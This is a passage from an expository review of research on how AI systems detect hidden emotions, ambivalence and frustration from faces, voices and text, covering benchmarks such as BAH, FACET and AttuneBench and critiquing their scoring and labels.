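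To check the labels, all three trained experts marked about ten randomly chosen videos. They agreed fairly well on whether a video contained ambivalence or hesitancy (0.65 on a version of kappa for more than two raters), but much less on which frames did (0.41). Both figures are rough because the sample was so small.

After each answer, participants could rate their own emotional response on a five-point scale. The team used these ratings only for its own analysis, not as labels. A high score on BAH therefore means that a system detects ambivalence where an expert does, which may not be where the speaker felt torn.

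### What the scores mean

The usual score on BAH is macro F1, the average of the F1 score for videos with ambivalence or hesitancy and the F1 score for videos without. Of the 525 test videos, 61% contain ambivalence or hesitancy, so always answering "yes" would score 0.38, always answering "no" would score 0.28, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49.

González-González and colleagues found ambivalence hard to detect with standard methods. When systems classified each frame, the best combination of channels scored 0.56, compared with 0.45 for a system that never reports ambivalence. For whole videos, a network that used face, voice and words scored 0.59. They also tested Video-LLaVA, a general model that takes video and text, without training it for the task. When told only to classify the emotion, it answered "non-ambivalent" every time and so scored 0.28. When also given a transcript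 and a one-sentence definition of ambivalence, it scored 0.63.

Later work often uses that 0.28 as a baseline. *PRISM-AH* (Chary, Parthiban and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.63 on a private set of 152 videos, scored by a competition's organisers, and described this as 2.24 times the baseline. But a system that never detects anything would match the baseline. The same untrained model, given the transcript and the definition, did about as well on the public test as the *PRISM-AH* system did on the private one.

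The competitions are part of the Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW) workshop series. In the 2025 edition, entrants had to judge individual frames from a smaller, earlier release of BAH. The system in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-8 Competition* (Savchenko, 2025) reached an F1 of 73.7% on the validation videos, against 70.0% for the organisers' baseline. It mostly fed face measurements and a numerical summary of the words into a small neural network. The gain from combining them was modest, since the face measurements alone reached 72.1% after some smoothing and filtering.

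The 2026 task was to judge whole videos, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (Berhili, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026) reports the highest published score among the 2026 systems covered here. Its abstract and results give that score as 0.76, but its conclusion gives 0.74. The next best system in its comparison, BROTHER, scored 0.75.

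| Method, on the 525 public test videos | Evidence used | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | None | 0.38 |
| Toss a coin | None | 0.49 |
| Video-LLaVA, without training for the task | Video, words and a definition | 0.63 |
| Chary and colleagues | Face, voice and words | 0.61 |
| Berhili and colleagues | Words only | 0.67 |
| Gu and colleagues | Voice and words | 0.70 |
| Berhili and colleagues | Face, voice and words | 0.76 |

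The experts' agreement with each other gives a rough idea of how much the systems can still improve. If the experts find ambivalence in about 60% of videos, a kappa of 0.65 means that two of them agree on roughly 83% of videos. Scoring one expert against another the way the systems are scored would then give a macro F1 of about 0.82, and the best system is not far below that. The systems are also small by the standards of late 2026, so larger models may well close the gap. A score above the experts' level might only mean that a system had learned the three annotators' habits.

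### How one system combines face, voice and words

Berhili and colleagues' system works in four steps. First, three separate networks, already trained on other data, turn the transcript, the sound and the video of the face into long sequences of numbers. Each item in a sequence represents a piece of a word, a moment of sound or a small patch of the face over a few frames. The system keeps these sequences whole instead of averaging them immediately, as other systems do, so that a two-second pause doesn't get lost in a 27-second average.

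In the second step, called cross-attention, the items in each channel can draw on relevant items in the other two. If a participant says "I should really go to the gym" and glances away, the items for "should" can draw on those for the glance, and the items for the glance can draw on those for the words. With three channels, there are six such directions. The network learns from the labelled videos which connections help it predict ambivalence.

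The third step shortens each enriched sequence to a single list of numbers and gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1, called the "gate". If the video is dark or the microphone is poor, the network can lower that channel's weight for that clip. The fourth step adds up the weighted channels, and a small classifier gives the probability that the video contains ambivalence or hesitancy, with anything above 0.5 counted as a yes.

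The best single-channel scores were 0.67 for words, 0.63 for sound and 0.57 for the face. Combining the channels raised the score nine points above words alone. Some of that gain may come from the more elaborate network, since the single-channel tests used simpler classifiers.

Other teams also found that words matter most. When Chary and colleagues removed the words from their trained system, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50, about chance. Removing the picture lowered the score by two points, and removing the sound raised it slightly. They also had a language model read each transcript along with a summary of when the strongest cues occurred. This helped only if the prompt included the experts' list of cues. Removing the summary of timings did not make the results worse.

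Words may predict ambivalence well because of the questions people were answering. One question is about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing, so an honest answer will describe potential ambivalence whether or not they feel torn at that moment. Answers also tend to reveal which question was asked, and Chary and colleagues even gave their language model the question's number. A baseline that guesses from the question alone would show how much of the 0.76 depends on anything the person did.

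Knowing the individual helps models, as it helped the annotators. In a test that used only the face, González-González and colleagues adapted their model to each new person with unlabelled videos of that person, which raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.54. Labelled videos raised it to 0.59. Participants' general attributes, such as age and sex, are a poor substitute. Chary and colleagues' system scored 0.56 with them and 0.61 without them.

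### When the face and the words disagree

Suppose the airline customer is on a video call and says "no worries" with a smile but in a flat, tired voice. Wang and Zhou (2026) explain in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* why this contradiction doesn't prove that she is hiding something. Her feelings may be mixed, with the smile and the voice each expressing a real part of them. She may always sound flat. Or her situation may explain the contradiction, for example if she is at the end of a night shift.

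BAH's codebook treats a person smiling while saying they are worried as a contradiction between channels, and therefore as possible evidence of ambivalence. A masking detector could treat the same clip as evidence of concealment. Barrett's objection that a facial expression has no fixed emotional meaning applies equally to a mismatch between face and voice.

Concealment can also leave no contradiction, because someone who is good at masking keeps her voice and words in line with her smile. A system that looks for contradictions would miss her and flag people who mask badly, have mixed feelings or simply have an unusual manner. Even for ambivalence, contradictions have proved less useful than expected. The BAH experts often marked ambivalence within a single channel. One 2026 entry, ConflictAwareAH, directly measured the differences between face, voice and words, and scored 0.69, about the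 same as Gu and colleagues' system, which did not use the face.

Two recent benchmarks test how multimodal language models handle conflicting emotional cues. According to Wang and Zhou, CA-MER contains clips in which the correct emotion matches the picture, clips in which it matches the sound, and clips in which the two agree. EmoMM tests models on matching cues, on conflicting cues, and with a channel missing. On both benchmarks, models relied too heavily on some channels when the cues disagreed. EmoMM reports that models made too little use of the video, a failure it calls "video contribution collapse". Both papers also present ways to shift a model's attention towards the channel it neglects.

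A model with this bias would help little on the customer's call, where a strained smile might be the only clue. Correcting the bias would help it read conflicting cues, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell when someone is deliberately hiding a feeling. A model can do well on both by choosing the right channel to trust.

Wang and Zhou propose a dataset but report no results. It would have separate labels for the emotion a person expresses, the emotion she feels, and whether she is concealing it. The labels for felt emotion and concealment would have to come from her own report or from how the researchers set up the recording. Wang and Zhou would also use software to alter existing clips, for instance by making a sad face neutral. They would use these clips only to test how models handle conflicting cues, because an edited face doesn't show that the person hid an emotion.

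Separate labels are the right remedy, and psychologists already know how to obtain them. Gross and Levenson told some of their film viewers to conceal their emotions, so they knew which ones were doing it. Recordings made that way would have reliable labels, although the masking would not be spontaneous. Wang and Zhou's plan for training their model is less convincing. They assume that one channel differs emotionally from the others and teach the model to exaggerate the difference. That would make it better at finding contradictions, which by their own argument is not the same as finding concealment.

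### Agreeing with the teacher

The study closest to everyday use took place in teaching sessions. In *AI-Based Analysis of Student Frustration*, Tokhtarov, Toxanbayeva and colleagues (2025) built a system to detect frustration from the face and voice, and tested it on 160 university students in Kazakhstan, some online and some in person. They provoked frustration with technical failures, difficult problems and slow feedback from instructors. The system was 84% accurate when measured against the instructors' assessments. In the European Union, the AI Act bans most emotion recognition in education.

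The system had trained partly on actors, so a score this close to its 85% on standard datasets is encouraging. It did worse on subtle frustration. The researchers also report that the voice was more informative than the face, especially when students masked their frustration or kept it to themselves. This is plausible because many people find it easier to control a smile than a tone of voice. But an instructor can confirm only the frustration she notices, so the finding mostly concerns students who didn't hide theirs completely.

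Scoring a system against an instructor's judgement can hide whether it detects masked frustration. In a hypothetical class of 100 students, twenty are visibly frustrated, ten are frustrated but mask it completely, and seventy are fine. The instructor identifies only the first twenty. A system that flags the same twenty scores 100%, although it misses everyone who is masking. A system that flags all thirty frustrated students scores 90%, because the ten masked students it finds count as errors. A system that flags the visibly frustrated students plus ten contented ones also scores 90%.

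If a university wants software to stand in for a teacher who can't watch 300 students at once, agreement with an instructor is still a reasonable goal. A product that promises to find what teachers miss would instead need to be tested against the students' own private ratings, as in the test proposed for the airline chat.

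## Recognition tests on voice and written conversation

An AI assistant can't see a customer's face over the phone or in a text chat. If she keeps her irritation out of her words, a phone assistant must rely only on her tone, and a chatbot only on the conversation so far.

Many voice assistants discard the speaker's tone by transcribing speech before passing it to a language model. The model receives the same "no worries" however the customer said it. Newer voice-native models process the audio directly, so in principle they could detect that she sounded fed up. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tests whether they do.

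### One question, four recordings

The researchers took 353 tasks from four standard benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction-following. A language model wrote a neutral spoken script for each task, then a second script in which the user sounds impatient but asks for the same thing. For example, the impatient script for one mathematics problem begins "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully". Speech software then read each script aloud twice, once in a calm tone and once in a frustrated one. This produced four recordings of each task in the same synthetic voice, or 1,412 clips in all.

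This 2×2 design separates wording from voice, which usually go together. When the wording is neutral in both clips, only the voice can explain a difference in how a model labels them.

The frustrated voice came out milder than intended. The software was instructed to sound "strongly frustrated and impatient", but a standard emotion recogniser classed 82% of the frustrated-voice clips as neutral. Ten listeners judged 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks to test whether people could hear the difference between the frustrated and calm voices. When the wording was neutral, they labelled 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts and 25% of the calm-voice excerpts as frustrated. They were correct in 65.3% of these judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

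Eight models then took the test. Six were commercial, including two of Google's Gemini models, and two were smaller models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Each model received every clip twice, once with an instruction to do the task and once with an instruction to ignore the words and label the tone "neutral" or "frustrated".

| Recording | Eight models: clips labelled frustrated | Human listeners: excerpts labelled frustrated |
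|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, neutral voice | 0–2.5% | 25% |
| Neutral wording, frustrated voice | 0–3.1% | 56% |
| Frustrated wording, neutral voice | 40–75% | 38% |
| Frustrated wording, frustrated voice | 41–77% | 63% |

The models' labels followed the words, even though the instructions were to ignore them. The wording also affected people's judgments, but the voice affected them more. The models were right 48–50% of the time on the same short excerpts the listeners heard.

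Most of the models can detect strong anger in a voice. Luo and colleagues also played the eight models recordings of actors speaking bland sentences in strong anger. Seven labelled 73–100% of those clips frustrated, while Muse Spark 1.3 labelled only 21% that way. None of the eight labelled any of the actors' neutral clips frustrated.

The models may detect mild frustration but tend not to report it. To test this, the researchers gave two models both recordings of the same neutral script and asked which sounded more frustrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 50% of the time and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 53%. But Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials and MiMo in 77%, regardless of which clip was the frustrated one. A bias that strong could hide some ability to detect frustration, so this test doesn't rule out underreporting.

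The voice made a little difference when the words already suggested frustration. Among clips with frustrated wording, MiMo-V2.6-Pro labelled 60% as frustrated when the voice was calm and 66% when it wasn't. The increase was 2.5 points or less for the other models. This pattern is a problem for detecting masked feelings, because someone who masks irritation on the phone usually keeps her words polite but lets some of it show in her voice. The models flagged almost no clips with that combination.

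### Where the tone gets lost

A model might fail to report a tone because the information never enters it or because it doesn't use that information. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. If the probe can sort frustrated clips from calm ones, those numbers contain information about the tone, even if the model's answers don't reflect it.

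Luo and colleagues probed the two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio. They scored how often the probe picked the frustrated recording from a pair with identical words, correcting for length because the frustrated recording was usually shorter. Midway through the part of each model that processes sound, the probe was right 67% of the time for Qwen and 69% for MiMo-Audio. At the last layer, in the position where the model produces its answer, those figures fell to 61% for Qwen and 54% for MiMo-Audio, which is within the margin of error of chance. Of its 353 clips with neutral words and a frustrated voice, Qwen labelled none as frustrated.

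So information about the tone enters the models and then weakens. MiMo-Audio seems to lose it entirely before answering, while Qwen retains some of it but doesn't use it. The paper's title is broader than this evidence supports, because nobody outside the companies can probe the six commercial models this way. A probe also can't show that a model represents the tone as frustration. Eighteen simple measurements of the sound, such as pitch, loudness and rate, separated the clips about as well (67%) as the models' own sound processing did.

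A second study, *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in a wider range of speaking styles. It used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispering. Probes on the sound-processing parts of four open models identified the style 82–85% of the time. When three of those models were asked to describe the tone, their descriptions matched the style only 20–54% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. One of them, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the whisper and the laugh.

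Koduru and colleagues attribute most of the difference between models to training. Qwen2-Audio, which was trained to produce only text, was right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni processes sound in nearly the same way but was also trained to produce speech, and it was right 54% of the time. Training a model to speak rewards it for tracking how speech sounds. The two models also differ in the component that passes sound to the language model, so training may not explain the whole gap between them.

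Qwen2.5-Omni flagged none of the frustrated voices in Luo and colleagues' study. In Koduru and colleagues' test, it recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech, but only 30% of sad speech, some of which it labelled "sleepy". Training a model to speak may therefore help it recognise striking vocal styles without making it sensitive to mild irritation.

### Robustness and not noticing

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on how well seven of the eight models did the tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that this steady performance counts as robustness only if the model detected the frustration. A model that missed it could perform just as steadily. A developer might still welcome the result, since an assistant shouldn't get worse at mathematics because the user is annoyed.

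By that standard, the models are robust to frustrated wording, because they often labelled it correctly and still did the tasks about equally well. Their steady performance with a frustrated voice does not show the same robustness. It might disappear once developers train models to pick up tone, so the researchers recommend retesting each new version.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 7.7 points higher on neutrally worded tasks when the voice was frustrated, although it labelled only 1.7% of those clips frustrated. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for the 24 comparisons the researchers made, but it disappeared when the wording was frustrated too, and they offer no explanation for it. A speaker's tone can apparently affect what a model does even if the model, when asked, labels the tone neutral.

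For tasks with free-form answers, Luo and colleagues also counted words and soothing phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand". Frustrated users got neither longer answers nor more soothing phrases, even when their wording expressed the frustration. This is weak evidence about customer service, because the instruction was to answer the task exactly. But it does show that a system can recognise an emotion without responding to it.

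The study tested only mild frustration, in English, using synthetic voices from one company's software. There was no real emotion to identify, so the correct answer was the tone the software had been told to produce. Each clip was a single request with no earlier conversation. A real caller on her third attempt may sound different, and a model could compare her tone with how she sounded on the first. These tests therefore show that current models miss a tone that most listeners can partly hear, but not how often models would miss a real customer's annoyance.

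### Frustration without angry words

A written conversation has an advantage over a single audio clip because evidence of the user's emotions accumulates with each message. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, studied 555 real conversations with an automated system that books appointments and transfers callers to the right department. Three of the company's experts read each conversation and judged that the user was frustrated in about a third of them.

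The company's own detector searched for swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 1%, because frustrated users rarely swore. Their messages averaged about three words, and they mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves. In one example, modelled on a real exchange, a user says he can come only after six because of work, and the system offers him the next free slot anyway.

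Language models did much better. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of frustration, a sentence or two about the service, and the whole conversation. Its recall was 96% and its precision 74%. When they added two worked examples to the prompt, precision rose to 92% but recall fell to 66%. The examples made the model flag frustration less often without making it much better overall, so a company has to decide whether it would rather miss frustration or raise false alarms.

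GPT-4o did much better with the whole conversation (macro F1 of 0.86) than with only the user's last message (0.67). Standard sentiment classifiers did worse with more of the conversation, partly because they classified the system's own apologies as negative feeling. All the methods did poorly on long negotiations, in which a user who turns down five appointments in a row may be content and just busy.

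These scores are encouraging for detecting frustration that an attentive reader would notice, but they are weaker evidence about frustration that users hide. The experts agreed only moderately (0.48 on a version of kappa), and nobody asked the callers how they felt. The prompt also listed repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long unresolved conversations as signs to look for. If the experts relied on the same signs, the model may have been detecting failed conversations, which is easier than detecting annoyance.

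### The message after a bad answer

The task looks much harder when the labels come from users' own reports. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. The researchers labelled a user's message "dissatisfied" if it came straight after such a reply, as 17.8% of the 824 messages did.

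Each system's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all levels of recall. The system ranks the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied, and its precision changes as a looser cut-off flags more of them. A random ranking would score 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages, and a perfect one would score 100%.

The best score was about 33%. The table gives results for three of the methods. BERT-small is a small language model the researchers trained for the task. GPT-5.1 received instructions but no examples. The outlier detector converts text into numbers and looks for messages unlike the others.

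| What the system received | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| The reply and the user's message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous message and this one | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

Adding the user's previous message raised the outlier detector's score by almost 13 points, and Saito and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that some messages mean little alone. One user asked for Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got it, and wrote "SHORTER". Read after the earlier request, this is plainly a complaint about the reply, or at least a demand to redo it. The second is that users may change how they write when a reply disappoints them. Among dissatisfied messages that scored high, those that benefited from the extra context were shorter (10 words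 on average against 28) and differed more in style from the message before.

The same reasoning applies to the airline customer. "No worries, I'll sort it out myself" is an ordinary sentence, but it is a change in style after two careful explanations of her problem. But the evidence for the style explanation is weak. The researchers compared dissatisfied messages only with other dissatisfied messages, so they didn't show that satisfied users change their style less. Some dissatisfied users don't change their style at all. The outlier detector missed one who wrote "10 more" and then "5 more" because the two messages were so similar.

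The previous message made no real difference to BERT-small and slightly lowered GPT-5.1's score. It helped little or not at all in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, although those collections were tiny (29 messages in Spanish). One Japanese user's message looks like a complaint because it corrects the assistant about which broadcast of a television series she meant, but she had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

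The paper gives too little attention to the first row of the table, where BERT-small did almost as well from ChatGPT's reply alone as from what the user wrote next. The user's words gave that classifier almost nothing beyond what it could guess from the quality or topic of the answer. GPT-5.1 did better with the user's message than with the reply. Each method's scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers split the data, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets, so small differences mean little. Still, a designer who wants to know when customers are unhappy might start by checking the system's own answers.

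The labels cover only people who kept writing, which matters for masking because a user who gave up in disgust after a bad reply left no next message to classify. Dissatisfaction is also broader than frustration, since people can find an answer inadequate without minding much.

The two studies set different tasks, so their results don't show that language models got worse between 2024 and 2026. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested whether models given whole conversations could match what experts noticed. Saito and colleagues gave their systems only one or two messages and compared the answers with what users privately reported. Many of those messages may contain no sign of what the users reported.

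### The word the writer chose

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely language models can name a feeling from its circumstances. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people said how they felt, with phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. The posts used 251 different emotion words. The researchers blanked out the emotion word in each post and asked 14 models to fill it in.

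Without examples, the best models found the exact word about 32% of the time. GPT-4o reached 36% when given four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts "angry" and "furious" as different. The researchers therefore broke each word down into eight basic emotions plus positive and negative feeling, and also counted matches where all ten agreed. GPT-4o's best score on that measure was 44%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

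The models overused "frustrated" and "anxious" where people had written "disheartened", "irritated", "restless" or "panicked". An assistant that made the same errors would tell many people with different feelings that they seem frustrated. The models also chose milder words, such as "afraid" for "terrified".

A single blank also leaves no room for mixed feelings. In one post, the writer felt "afraid" after getting a role in a film, but may well have been pleased too.

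Three emotion experts then judged 213 posts in which GPT-4o's answer clearly differed from the author's, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the result is best treated as a tie, even though each author had said what she felt. Scoring the model against the experts' choices would therefore have raised its score without bringing its answers any closer to what the authors said they felt.

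The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. But these writers wanted readers to know how they felt, and someone hiding her annoyance from a chatbot gives it far fewer clues.

### What a model represents about the other speaker

The probes on voice models tested for traces of a tone, while researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have used text to study a more abstract question, whether a model keeps track of what each speaker feels. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, and they could then measure how strongly that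 pattern appears when the model processes other text.

Context changed these patterns in sensible ways. In one test, a user says their marriage has lately been really good in one version and really hard in the other, then describes a big party for their tenth wedding anniversary in the same words. In the model's later layers, the pattern for "happy" stayed weaker during the party sentence when the marriage was in trouble. A model that works this way could treat cheerful words differently after bad news, which it needs to do to read "no worries" correctly.

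The team also used dialogues in which they varied two speakers' emotions independently. They found one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. So while Claude writes its reply, it has a separate representation of the user's emotion. The same patterns appeared in conversations between two people, so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant.

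However, an emotion pattern doesn't always reflect what the user feels. When a user said he felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the pattern for "terrified" rose. The pattern reflected the model's assessment of the situation, so a monitoring tool that treated it as the user's mood would be badly wrong.

Hidden emotions were the hardest to recognize. The researchers generated dialogues, including some in which a character is assigned an emotion but hides it, and trained a probe to identify that emotion from the model's activity while the character speaks. On new dialogues of the same kind, the probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. On a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe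 had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

This failure is a reason to be cautious about any high score on scripted concealment. In those dialogues, an introduction described the character's emotion beforehand, but a real customer doesn't announce what she is about to hide. The team did find a pattern for what they call "deflected emotion", as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make someone angry. This seems closer to what a masking detector would need, but it represents the kind of situation, and some people in such situations really are calm.

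### How many flags would be right

Even a detector that works fairly well can be wrong most of the time, if the state it looks for is uncommon. Suppose a detector flags 56% of frustrated messages and 25% of calm ones, like the listeners in Luo and colleagues' study. Suppose also that 17.8% of messages come from frustrated users, borrowing the share of dissatisfied messages in Saito and colleagues' data. The rates come from two different studies, one of synthetic voices and one of written chats, so the result is only an illustration. In 1,000 messages, the detector would do this:

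| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 100 | 78 | 178 |
| Calm | 206 | 616 | 822 |

It raises 306 flags, of which 100, about one in three, are correct. The rest are for people who were not frustrated. It also misses 78 frustrated users.

In general, if p is the share of frustrated messages, r the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of calm messages that it flags by mistake, then

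precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Because calm messages are so much more common, f strongly affects the share of flags that are right. With r and p unchanged, f would have to fall from 25% to about 12% for half the flags to be right, and to about 1.3% for nine in ten.

Precision also improves if the system uses context to check for frustration only where it is likely. For example, if half of all customers are annoyed after getting three wrong answers in a row, and the same detector is used only at that point, about 69% of its flags would be correct.

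## Tests of how models respond to hidden feelings and ambivalence

Correctly detecting that a customer is annoyed helps her only if the reply improves. FACET, the 480-item test by Lv and colleagues, is useful because it measures both recognition and replies in the same models. It has an answer key for 300 items, and the other 180 ask the model to reply to someone describing a problem.

Psychologists and psychotherapists designed templates for the test items, and OpenAI's o3 drafted a first batch for them to rewrite. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote more than 800 further candidates in the same style, and the experts selected and revised the final set. Each item exists in Chinese and English. Nine models from 2025 took the test, including Claude Sonnet 4.

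### Hurt or resistance

Every model did worse on hidden emotion than on apparent emotion. In English, GPT-5 scored 60.3% on apparent emotion but 31.9% on hidden emotion, where no model scored above 38.3%. The dialogue ranks in the table come from the items that required a reply.

| Model | Apparent, English | Hidden, English | Hidden, Chinese | Dialogue rank, English | Dialogue rank, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
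| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 38.3% | 57.2% | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 33.3% | 48.2% | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 31.9% | 57.6% | 8 | 9 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 46.9% | 30.8% | 49.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 52.8% | 30.6% | 49.8% | 4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9% | 25.8% | 51.1% | 2 | 4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47.5% | 24.7% | 35.6% | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.3% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 9 | 6 |
| Kimi-k2 | 47.5% | 23.3% | 38.3% | 1 | 2 |

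Each recognition task has only 60 items, so a six-point gap between two models may be due to chance. GPT-5's 28-point drop is too large to be due to chance. Mixed emotions don't explain the drop either, because about a third of the items in each task have more than one correct emotion.

In one hidden-emotion item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, offers no specific criticism and dwells on his own seniority. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts labelled the junior colleague's emotion as aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models answered "grievance". They interpreted the reply as a sign of hurt, while the experts thought he was politely pushing back. Lv and colleagues found this confusion across models and in both languages.

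The mistake matters because someone who is hurt may want comfort, while someone who is resisting wants an answer. Comforting him would dodge his question, just as the senior employee did. The airline customer might also feel dodged if a chatbot sympathised with her after three wrong answers but still didn't correct the name on her ticket.

The experts' reading is plausible but debatable. A man whose work has just been called immature could well be both hurt and resistant. Exact matching also marks a model wrong for answering "annoyance" or "resentment" instead of "dissatisfaction". Some answers outside the emotion tasks are even more debatable. In one question, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who behaved promiscuously at his bachelor party. The key's best answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Suggesting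 that she ask the groom directly counts as wrong, though many sensible people would choose it.

The English scores may also suffer from translation. GPT-5 got 57.6% of the hidden emotions right in Chinese, only about nine points below its score on apparent ones. Lv and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers leave more unsaid and that models struggle to convey this in English. But the researchers also chose FACET's 62 emotion labels to suit Chinese, and some of the English ones are odd. The positive emotions include "complacency", for instance. A model could understand a scene and still fail to guess which English word the experts had in mind.

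Lv and colleagues also don't report how people score on the same items, so 38% could be far below what an attentive reader would manage or close to it. FACET is good evidence that hidden emotions are harder than apparent ones for these models, but an airline can't use it to judge whether its human agents would do any better.

Mixed signals caused another kind of error on the items where models graded suicide risk on five levels. When a user complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday, several models rated the risk as elevated. They seem to have given the complaint too much weight. Developers may prefer this error to missing someone in danger, but a person who gets a crisis message after complaining about work may stop confiding in the chatbot.

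### Good recognition, poor dialogue

A judge compared two models' replies to the same message and decided which was better and by how much. Repeated comparisons gave each model a chess-style rating. The judge considered whether each reply had a fitting tone, showed understanding, helped the person explore the feeling, offered useful ways to cope, and sounded natural.

Recognition accuracy did not predict these ratings. GPT-5 came second in both languages across all the items with an answer key, but it ranked eighth of nine in English dialogue and last in Chinese. Kimi-k2 was well behind GPT-5 on recognition but ranked first in English dialogue and second in Chinese. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the English dialogue comparisons between the two that did not end in a draw. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and dialogue rating works out at about −0.3 in each language, where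 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship.

One user wrote that she had taken the day off for her wedding anniversary and cooked a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife the week before. She forced herself to smile through the meal. Doubao asked whether it had felt like something was stuck in her chest, and pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

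Doubao's reply is warmer, but the model didn't have to detect anything hidden, because the woman who had masked her feelings from her husband told the chatbot outright that she was deeply hurt. When the feeling is stated in a dialogue item, a model that is poor at recognition can still answer well, which may be one reason the two scores are unrelated. A stricter test would omit her statement and measure which models still responded to the hurt.

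The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested. The researchers chose it after comparing several models' judgements with those of three psychologists on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more overall (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.64), but Gemini agreed with them more on which replies sounded natural, which the researchers prioritised. Gemini showed little sign of favouring its own replies, since it ranked its English ones seventh.

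The judging instructions put GPT-5's style at a disadvantage by penalizing lists, stock phrases and English replies of more than 300 words. Psychologists wrote these criteria, and many distressed people may agree with them, but no users rated the replies. GPT-5 ranked second in English for helping people cope. Its low overall rank mostly reflects its tone, and a wife who wanted to know how to raise the matter with her husband might have preferred GPT-5's list of options.

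### Newer models and people's own labels

Newer models have replaced all nine. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested some of their successors, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a different task that avoids several of FACET's weaknesses. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with unnamed models on assigned topics such as money, friends or hobbies. They tagged the moments when their mood shifted, and after each conversation they reviewed every turn and wrote the reply they had wanted.

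The eleven models being tested then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted the participants' tags. Ten of them scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on F1, and the other scored 0.106. These scores are low, but the tags were optional, there were 20 emotions to choose from, and the participants' words may not have shown every feeling they tagged.

The models also predicted how each participant would rank three replies to each message: the original, a version that took the participant's stated preferences into account, and the one the participant had written. Opus 4.7 did best, predicting the preferred reply in 64.6% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran slightly counter to the participants'. Perhaps these models ranked polished model prose above what an ordinary person wrote.

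Lubrano and colleagues conclude that recognising emotions, predicting preferences and writing good replies are largely separate abilities. Their evidence on recognition is weaker than it looks, because the ten models scored almost the same, which makes it impossible to tell whether better recognition would help. Eleven participants are also too few to represent users in general. The preference results are stronger evidence, since the participants judged the replies themselves and the models often failed to predict what they wanted.

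In one test similar to the airline chat, models had to identify what had felt off in conversations that participants had rated poorly. Opus 4.7 almost never could, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Scores this close to zero may reflect a problem with the answer format, especially since the older Opus 4.6 did not have this problem. But if the failure is real, a model can be the best at choosing between replies and still be unable to identify why a user is dissatisfied.

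### Answering someone who is torn

Systems trained on the BAH videos are meant to detect when a person is torn about a change. Motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling method from the 1980s, offers a way to respond. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing rather than arguing for change. Counsellors call statements in favour of change "change talk" and those in favour of carrying on "sustain talk".

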